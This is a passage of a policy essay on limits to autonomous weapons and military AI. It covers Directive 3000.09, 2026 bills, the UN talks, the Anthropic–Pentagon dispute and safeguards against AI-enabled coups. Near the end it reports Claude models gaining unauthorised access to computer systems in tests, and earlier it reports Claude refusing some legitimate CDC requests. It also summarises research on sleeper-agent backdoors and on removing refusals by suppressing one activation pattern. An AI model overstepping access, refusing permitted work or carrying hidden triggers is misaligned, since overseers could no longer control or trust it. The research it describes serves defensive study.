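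Germany's constitution is stricter. It allows soldiers to fight organised, armed insurgents only when the police can't cope, and the government must withdraw them if either chamber of parliament demands it. China hardly needs an exception for emergencies, because the People's Armed Police, a large paramilitary force for internal security, answers to the military commission that Xi Jinping heads.

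### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's own rules affect which autonomous weapons are available when a president deploys the military. The most important of these rules since 2012 has been Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but nobody has to approve each target or be able to steer it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that suits every situation.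 Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the latest version of the directive, from January 2023, left key terms ambiguous.

For example, a commander could probably meet the standard by launching a hundred drones to destroy any armoured vehicle in a certain valley within the next hour. He has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, although he doesn't know which vehicles the drones will hit. The directive doesn't specify whom he may attack, because other laws govern that.

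Autonomous weapons that the directive covers need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019, seven years after the review requirement took effect, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no project had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it each time.

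All the reviewers work for the president, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. The directive also applies only to the Defense Department, so the police and ICE could buy autonomous weapons without that review.

The Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidance on AI. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the department's guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Ten projects are too few to judge the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the guidelines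 had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. These orders are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum defines the chain of command as the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A weapon that refuses unlawful orders is compatible with this definition, but the memorandum doesn't call for one or specify what a machine should do when the president's order conflicts with the law.

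The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December. It has to tell congressional committees about any change within 30 days but doesn't have to tell the public, so it may have made changes that outsiders don't know about. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that he saw much more continuity than change in the memorandum. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also favours an update, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

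The military has already changed its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers guidance from April 2026 that describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. According to the guidance, humans currently initiate the actions. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true because the guidance is about the future, but the directive doesn't require the practice the official described.

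Even critics of the rewrite often focus on foreign wars. Democratic Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would protect civilians in countries that host American forces and stop adversaries from tricking autonomous weapons into hitting the wrong people.

### Two bills on weapons and surveillance

Congress could turn these policies into law, which a president can't change alone. Two bills from 2026 would limit both autonomous weapons and AI surveillance by the Defense Department.

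Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. According to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*, the bill would bar the department from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI to spy on Americans, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* describes the spying ban more narrowly, as a ban on AI-aided mass surveillance, and links the bill to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The ban on unauthorised killing would go further than Directive 3000.09, but a lot would depend on what counts as authorisation, since the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets did authorise the strikes.

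Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, introduced in June, would regulate autonomous weapons without banning them. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, a designated human commander would keep ultimate authority over any use of force by weapons with AI. The Pentagon would have to record how it selected targets and review a weapon again after major changes to its AI. Employees could report misuse anonymously and would have legal protection, which would partly make up for automation leaving fewer people who know enough to report it.

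Schiff said that the HALO Act would protect Americans from "unlawful domestic surveillance" (Güldoğan, 2026), but much AI surveillance is lawful. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to profile people based solely on constitutionally protected activities. If an AI analyst combined someone's attendance at protests with a foreign contact or an old arrest, the Pentagon could argue that the profile wasn't based solely on the protests. The bill would also forbid acquiring personal data in violation of federal privacy protections, but those protections generally don't stop agencies from buying data from brokers.

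A stronger provision of the HALO Act applies the same restrictions to any help the Pentagon gives other federal agencies, so ICE could not ask a military intelligence unit to build a profile that the unit may not build for itself. ICE could still build the profile with its own software, because both bills regulate only the Defense Department.

Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. Their best chance of passing was the annual defence bill, but the Senate Armed Services Committee mostly chose a different text by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this text is less specific than the rival bills about protection from domestic surveillance. It would write into law the directive's human judgment standard and review process, and would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch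 a nuclear weapon, a ban Slotkin also wanted.

The committee's draft also requires that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. A drone without a radio, like Russia's V2U of late 2025, probably couldn't meet this requirement, although flying without one is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. The draft assigns a testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

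The House committee's version only tells the Pentagon to update its directive and lets the Pentagon decide most of the details. Lawmakers were still circulating possible language for the final bill in November, including limits on chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. Slotkin's and Schiff's bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before the new Congress meets in January. The Democrats could reintroduce them with majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but those majorities are too small to override a veto.

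The defence bill may also determine who commands autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the president can create such a command himself, but that the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander and some of its planned budget powers may need legislation. The Senate committee supports a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the final bill may not support it. If most autonomous weapons came under one command, a faction planning a coup would have fewer officers to win over. Keeping the weapons spread across the army, navy and air force would be less efficient but would make a coup harder.

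### The UN talks

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

In the General Assembly, a majority can outvote objectors, but its resolutions don't bind anyone. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to continue discussions on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later, the United States and Israel joined the opponents of a similar resolution, which passed 164 to 6, with seven abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in the assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on an instrument, according to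 Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

An expert group under the convention has drafted possible terms, which in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase almost as flexible as the Pentagon's. By November 2026, the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding.

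The convention's review conference in Geneva was supposed to decide what happened next. It began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November, after talks through the night. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia deliberately dragged out the talks. Ukraine, which uses more AI-guided drones than most countries, was among those that supported a protocol or could accept one.

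Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The expert group now has two years to write it and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The agreement commits opponents of a treaty to working on a text, but they can still block it in 2028.

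China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle since 2018, but its proposed definition is so narrow that hardly any weapon would meet it. To be banned, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would do the most to prevent domestic coercion, because a ruler using force against citizens would mainly target people rather than military equipment. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as amended in 2001, doesn't apply to riots and other internal disturbances. The countries writing a new protocol to it could give the protocol a wider scope. If they don't, even a binding ban would not prohibit a government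 from using autonomous weapons on protesters.

### Limits on production and exports

None of these rules or proposals limits how many autonomous weapons a government may build or store. The Pentagon reviews each type of weapon, and once it approves one, the military can buy as many as Congress pays for. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, because its framers feared a standing army. This rule limits a stockpile of drones less than an army of soldiers, who leave if nobody pays them. Drones already in a warehouse would still be there after funding ended, though their batteries and software will age.

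Other treaties have limited production or stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans both, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks. A 1990 treaty limited NATO and the Soviet-led alliance to 20,000 tanks each in Europe and let inspectors count them. It collapsed after Russia withdrew in 2023.

The ban on anti-personnel mines may be a better guide to what will happen with autonomous weapons. When the convention's members couldn't agree on a ban in the 1990s, Canada and other countries negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries eventually joined, and the trade in these mines almost disappeared. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion. Countries that want a ban on autonomous weapons could also write their own treaty, but those with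 the most advanced weapons would probably not join, and members might leave if they feared an attack.

Blinding lasers were easier to ban than autonomous weapons are. Countries prohibited their use in 1995, before any army had come to rely on them. Ukraine and Russia already use AI guidance to get drones through jamming, so they would have much more to lose from a ban.

Export rules can restrain only governments that don't make their own drones. EU countries must refuse an arms export if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the weapons for internal repression. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to consider similar risks, but the United States and Russia don't belong to it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among 35 countries, is strictest about drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, far more than any quadcopter can manage.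 China restricts some drone exports, but Myanmar's junta still bought large numbers of Chinese drones to use in its civil war.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on tanks, which are large and recognisable enough for inspectors to count. An autonomous quadcopter can look exactly like one that needs a pilot, because the difference is in the software. An army could remove the targeting software before an inspection and reinstall it in minutes afterwards. Inspectors would need access to the code, but armies keep it secret because an enemy who had it could look for ways to fool the drone. Even with the code, nobody can reliably predict what a neural network will do in every situation.

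Physical evidence can help, as it did after the Zaporizhzhia attack, but investigators could examine it only once Russia had used the weapons. And an antenna on a drone wouldn't prove that a human chose its target.

In 2013, the researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking attacks instead of weapons. Armies would record every attack, including who authorised it. They would give an international body a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anybody alters the record. If another country questioned an attack, the army would have to produce a record that matched the fingerprint. This could expose later tampering, but not a record that was false from the start. It also wouldn't show what the weapons could do with different software.

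Verification should be easier within a democracy than between countries, because a court or legislature can inspect secret code without giving it to a foreign army. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon keep the data and logic behind each choice of target, and investigators could compare these records with operators' sworn testimony. This works only if the court or legislature can make the military hand over its records, and a president who used autonomous weapons to seize power would have a strong reason to refuse.

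## Limits set by AI companies and built into machines

A company that makes AI can refuse to sell it for uses that the law allows, and engineers can build machines that won't carry out certain orders. Either could replace some of the restraint that soldiers and officials have placed on rulers by refusing orders. The best evidence on company refusals comes from 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US military use it for two purposes.

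### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, describes the original terms. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

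That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked for "any lawful use" terms, which let a government use an AI model for anything the law permits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put such terms in all its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

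Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

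At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

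### Two lawsuits

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The law at issue in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

The Pentagon had first told Lin that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. But Anthropic showed that once a model is running on Pentagon systems, the company can't change it or see what users type. The government then argued that Anthropic might subvert a future version. Lin found no evidence for this and concluded that the government was unlawfully punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court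 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

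On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that the law in this case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product in a way that affects how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if it has "noble intentions". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its products.

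The two courts also described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin found that the limits on Pentagon use were "purely contractual" and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both statements can be true, because Lin was describing the version of Claude already in use, and a company can train the next version to refuse more. The Pentagon's worry about refusals had some basis. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

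Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

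### Who should decide what is acceptable

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Both sides traded insults, but the dispute also involves a serious argument about democracy. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a company could decide what an army may do, it would hold some of the unaccountable power that people fear from AI.

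The Pentagon also objected that a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to their limits. Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon disputes this because an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

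Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. In his February statement, Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said it is legal only where the law hasn't caught up with AI. His example was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant. He objected to autonomous weapons because today's AI is too unreliable to control them and they lack proper oversight, but he did not reject them in principle, and he offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability. Better AI would therefore weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons but make its objection to surveillance more urgent.

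The Pentagon's democratic argument is stronger against the refusal on surveillance, where Anthropic substituted its own political judgement for a decision Congress could have made. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic did what any responsible manufacturer should do when it thinks its product isn't fit for a job. Even the judges who seemed inclined to side with the Pentagon doubted that AI is predictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them calling AI "a fundamental black box".

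Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But much of the surveillance that worried Anthropic is legal, so a promise to obey the law doesn't address its objection.

Declining to sell AI to the Pentagon also doesn't give a company a veto, because the Pentagon could buy from other companies. Whether the Pentagon may punish a company for declining is a harder question. Anthropic says the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Seventeen former national security officials warned in a court filing that such penalties would discourage other developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

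### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Elon Musk's AI company xAI accepted "any lawful use" terms for classified work before Anthropic's deadline, according to press reports from February. Little else is public about xAI's contract.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The excerpts it published allow the Pentagon to use its AI for all lawful purposes, but bar the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This adds little to existing rules, because Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each target. After public criticism, OpenAI announced revised terms on 2 March that bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon,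 such as the National Security Agency, would need a further agreement to use the AI.

On paper, the revised terms address the gap in the law that Anthropic had complained about. But they cover only "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon could argue that they don't apply to information about Americans that it collects while watching foreigners. OpenAI has not published the full contract. It says that its safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's were, because its models run only in the cloud, under safety software that it controls, and its own security-cleared staff are involved. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to his employees. Running a model in the cloud makes it hard to use inside a drone that has no radio link, but the model could still choose targets for other weapons.

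The Information reported that Google reached a similar agreement for classified work in April. The contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". It states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. A statement of intended use is much weaker than a ban, particularly if the seller can't see how the buyer uses the product.

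### What a company's refusal can achieve

The Pentagon could still get advanced AI after Anthropic's refusal, because several rivals were willing to supply it. Suppose five companies could do the work and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing an abusive request. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the government would find a willing supplier about 67% of the time.

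Google's earlier experience was similar. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's refusal may have delayed the programme, but other companies took over the work, and Maven became one of the US military's main AI systems.

A company's refusal is even less effective when other models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are openly published, because a government can download such a model, run it on its own computers and retrain it without asking the developer. Fairly good open models are already cheap enough to use for mass surveillance of a whole population's messages. Ukraine's AI-guided drones generally use small image-recognition programs rather than large language models like Claude, so Anthropic's refusal would hardly affect them. A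 refusal matters most when a company can do something that its rivals can't. Even then, the government might try to compel the company to help, as Hegseth threatened to do.

A refusal can still inform the public and encourage others to set limits. The dispute made many people aware that the government can legally buy data about them, and OpenAI revised its terms within days. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Senator Slotkin's bill to restrict military AI also followed the dispute. None of this stops a determined government from obtaining such tools, but it makes obtaining them quietly harder.

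Anthropic's limits would also leave most of the world unprotected. Its surveillance limit covers Americans, and its contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence. Companies in China have much less freedom to refuse, because a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

### Models trained to refuse unlawful orders

Safeguards built into machines could work even when the company and its customer both want to break the rules. Forethought recommends several that would make AI harder to use in a coup. The table compares six, including some Forethought doesn't emphasise.

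| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse unlawful orders | Machines carrying out illegal orders | Anyone able to retrain or replace the model |
| Approval by several people | One person acting alone | Whoever chooses the approvers or controls the software |
| Tamper-evident logs | Officials secretly changing the record | The agency, if it can run the system without logging |
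| Independent audits | Hidden loyalties | Whoever controls the auditors' access |
| Several suppliers | One company secretly controlling a whole force | Officials in charge of purchasing |
| A cap on the force one person can direct | A commander seizing power with his own machines | The head of state, unless the law prevents it |

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should train AI agents to refuse illegal actions before anyone uses them. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that are loyal to their users but disregard the law. The threat of prison may make human henchmen hesitate, but it doesn't work on a machine. They also argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and that any AI agents governments use for their most powerful functions should be law-following.

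Anthropic already trains Claude to do something similar. Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its general-purpose models to behave, says that Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution doesn't fully apply to some specialised models, and nobody has tested whether an AI model would refuse in a real coup.

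Models may also break the law without orders. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Training a model to follow rules therefore doesn't guarantee that it will follow them.

A ruler could hide an unlawful purpose by giving a machine one small task at a time. An officer told to find the 14 people on the South Korean defence minister's list could have given an AI system one phone number at a time and said each belonged to a suspected spy. To refuse, the system would have needed to identify the phones' owners and recognise that the officer's explanation might be false.

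A law-following model would also comply with oppressive orders that are legal. For example, it might use purchased phone location data to list everyone who had attended three protests. Terms that permit "any lawful use" have the same limitation. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law and then have the machines help enforce it.

Removing the training can be easy for someone who has the model's weights. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing this pattern made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and left most of their other abilities unaffected. A government that stole a company's weights, or compelled the company to share them, might be able to do the same.

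The D.C. Circuit's ruling also creates a legal obstacle. If training a model to refuse a task counts as "manipulating" it, a company that trains its model to follow the law could risk the same designation Anthropic received. The Pentagon might not object to a model that refuses only clearly illegal orders. But disputes are most likely when the law is unclear, and the government will probably want its own lawyers to decide those cases.

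### Approvals, logs and audits

Requiring several people to approve an order can help even if each usually obeys. If three officials must approve, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. That chance can be much lower if the ruler picks all three for their loyalty, or if each expects the others to approve.

Armed forces have long required more than one person to take part in launching nuclear weapons. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, but another officer whose consent he needed, Vasily Arkhipov, objected. Other witnesses dispute the story. In the United States, at least two people must act together to launch a nuclear missile. This rule guards against a rogue crew, but it does not restrain the president, who can order a launch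 alone.

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide an order afterwards. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. If a court regularly receives a copy of the latest fingerprint, the agency can't quietly rewrite the whole log. Web browsers rely on a similar system to check the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2015, it helped Google discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's websites without permission.

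A log doesn't stop anyone from giving an unlawful order. It is useful only if somebody independent can read it, because an agency that keeps the only copy of its records is unlikely to report itself. The version of Claude built for the government recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

Audits could find a model that secretly obeys somebody outside the institution that uses it. The Pentagon fears a form of this problem, in which Anthropic subverts a future version of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the danger is real, it applies to every supplier, and the Pentagon needs to audit all of them.

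In a small 2025 test of such audits at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This suggests that auditors need access that companies may not want to give them. The teams' task was also easier than finding a backdoor whose makers want to avoid detection. In earlier work, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training.

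### Dividing control of the machines

Buying from several suppliers reduces the damage that one compromised company can do. If one company's drones were loyal to its chief executive, machines from other companies could oppose them. This works only if the systems are independent, since drones from five manufacturers that all use the same AI model could all have the same hidden loyalty. Having several suppliers protects a government from its suppliers better than it protects citizens from their government, because it also makes it easier for the government to get around a company that refuses its demands, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

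Forethought proposes that nobody should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Tom Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated force might be enough. If nobody could direct more than 1%, a plotter would have to recruit nine other commanders, any of whom could refuse or report the plan. The software itself would have to enforce the cap, and no administrator should be able to raise it alone.

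Nobody has tested such a cap on an automated army, but rulers have long divided human forces for similar reasons. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed where a ruler has armed units outside the regular military, but that creating a new one can provoke a coup because officers resent the competition. These divisions usually protect the ruler from his officers. To also protect citizens from the ruler, a cap would have to apply to the commander-in-chief, who in most countries has authority over all the armed forces.

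### Amodei's proposals of June 2026

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following orders. He suggests that a court or legal review panel might have an "off switch", that developers might train the weapons to look for and obey legitimate authority, or that governments might use both methods.

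An off switch controlled by judges would be difficult to use in a crisis. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin granted its request for emergency relief 17 days later, which is fast for a court but far too slow to stop an attempt like the one in South Korea. Judges would need to be on call, able to act within minutes, and reliably informed of what the machines were doing. A drone with no radio link also couldn't receive the shutdown signal.

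Engineers could make weapons that stop working unless a court renews their permission every day. That would give an enemy a reason to attack the court or its communications. A plotter who gained control of the off switch could also disable the loyal part of the force while keeping his own weapons working. Several people in different institutions would therefore need to share control of the switch, which would make it slower to use.

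Amodei also proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including in law enforcement. This would cover the police forces and civilian agencies that the Posse Comitatus Act leaves out. But it would allow drones with human pilots and weapons whose operators approve each target after a few seconds, so a small group of loyal operators could do a lot of harm without breaking the ban.

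His other two proposals concern civil liberties. He wants to stop the government from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis. A ban would probably do more against mass surveillance than any one company's refusal, because it would apply whichever AI model an agency used. He also wants people facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That could help someone challenge a wrong accusation, but not someone who doesn't know the government is watching them, and it would also increase demand for Anthropic's products.

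Amodei doesn't think governments or companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one check on companies, and says the industry should go further. With the essay, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing AI models and a policy framework on job losses, and promised substantial funding to support them. It did not announce a draft law or funding for the proposals on autonomous weapons and surveillance.
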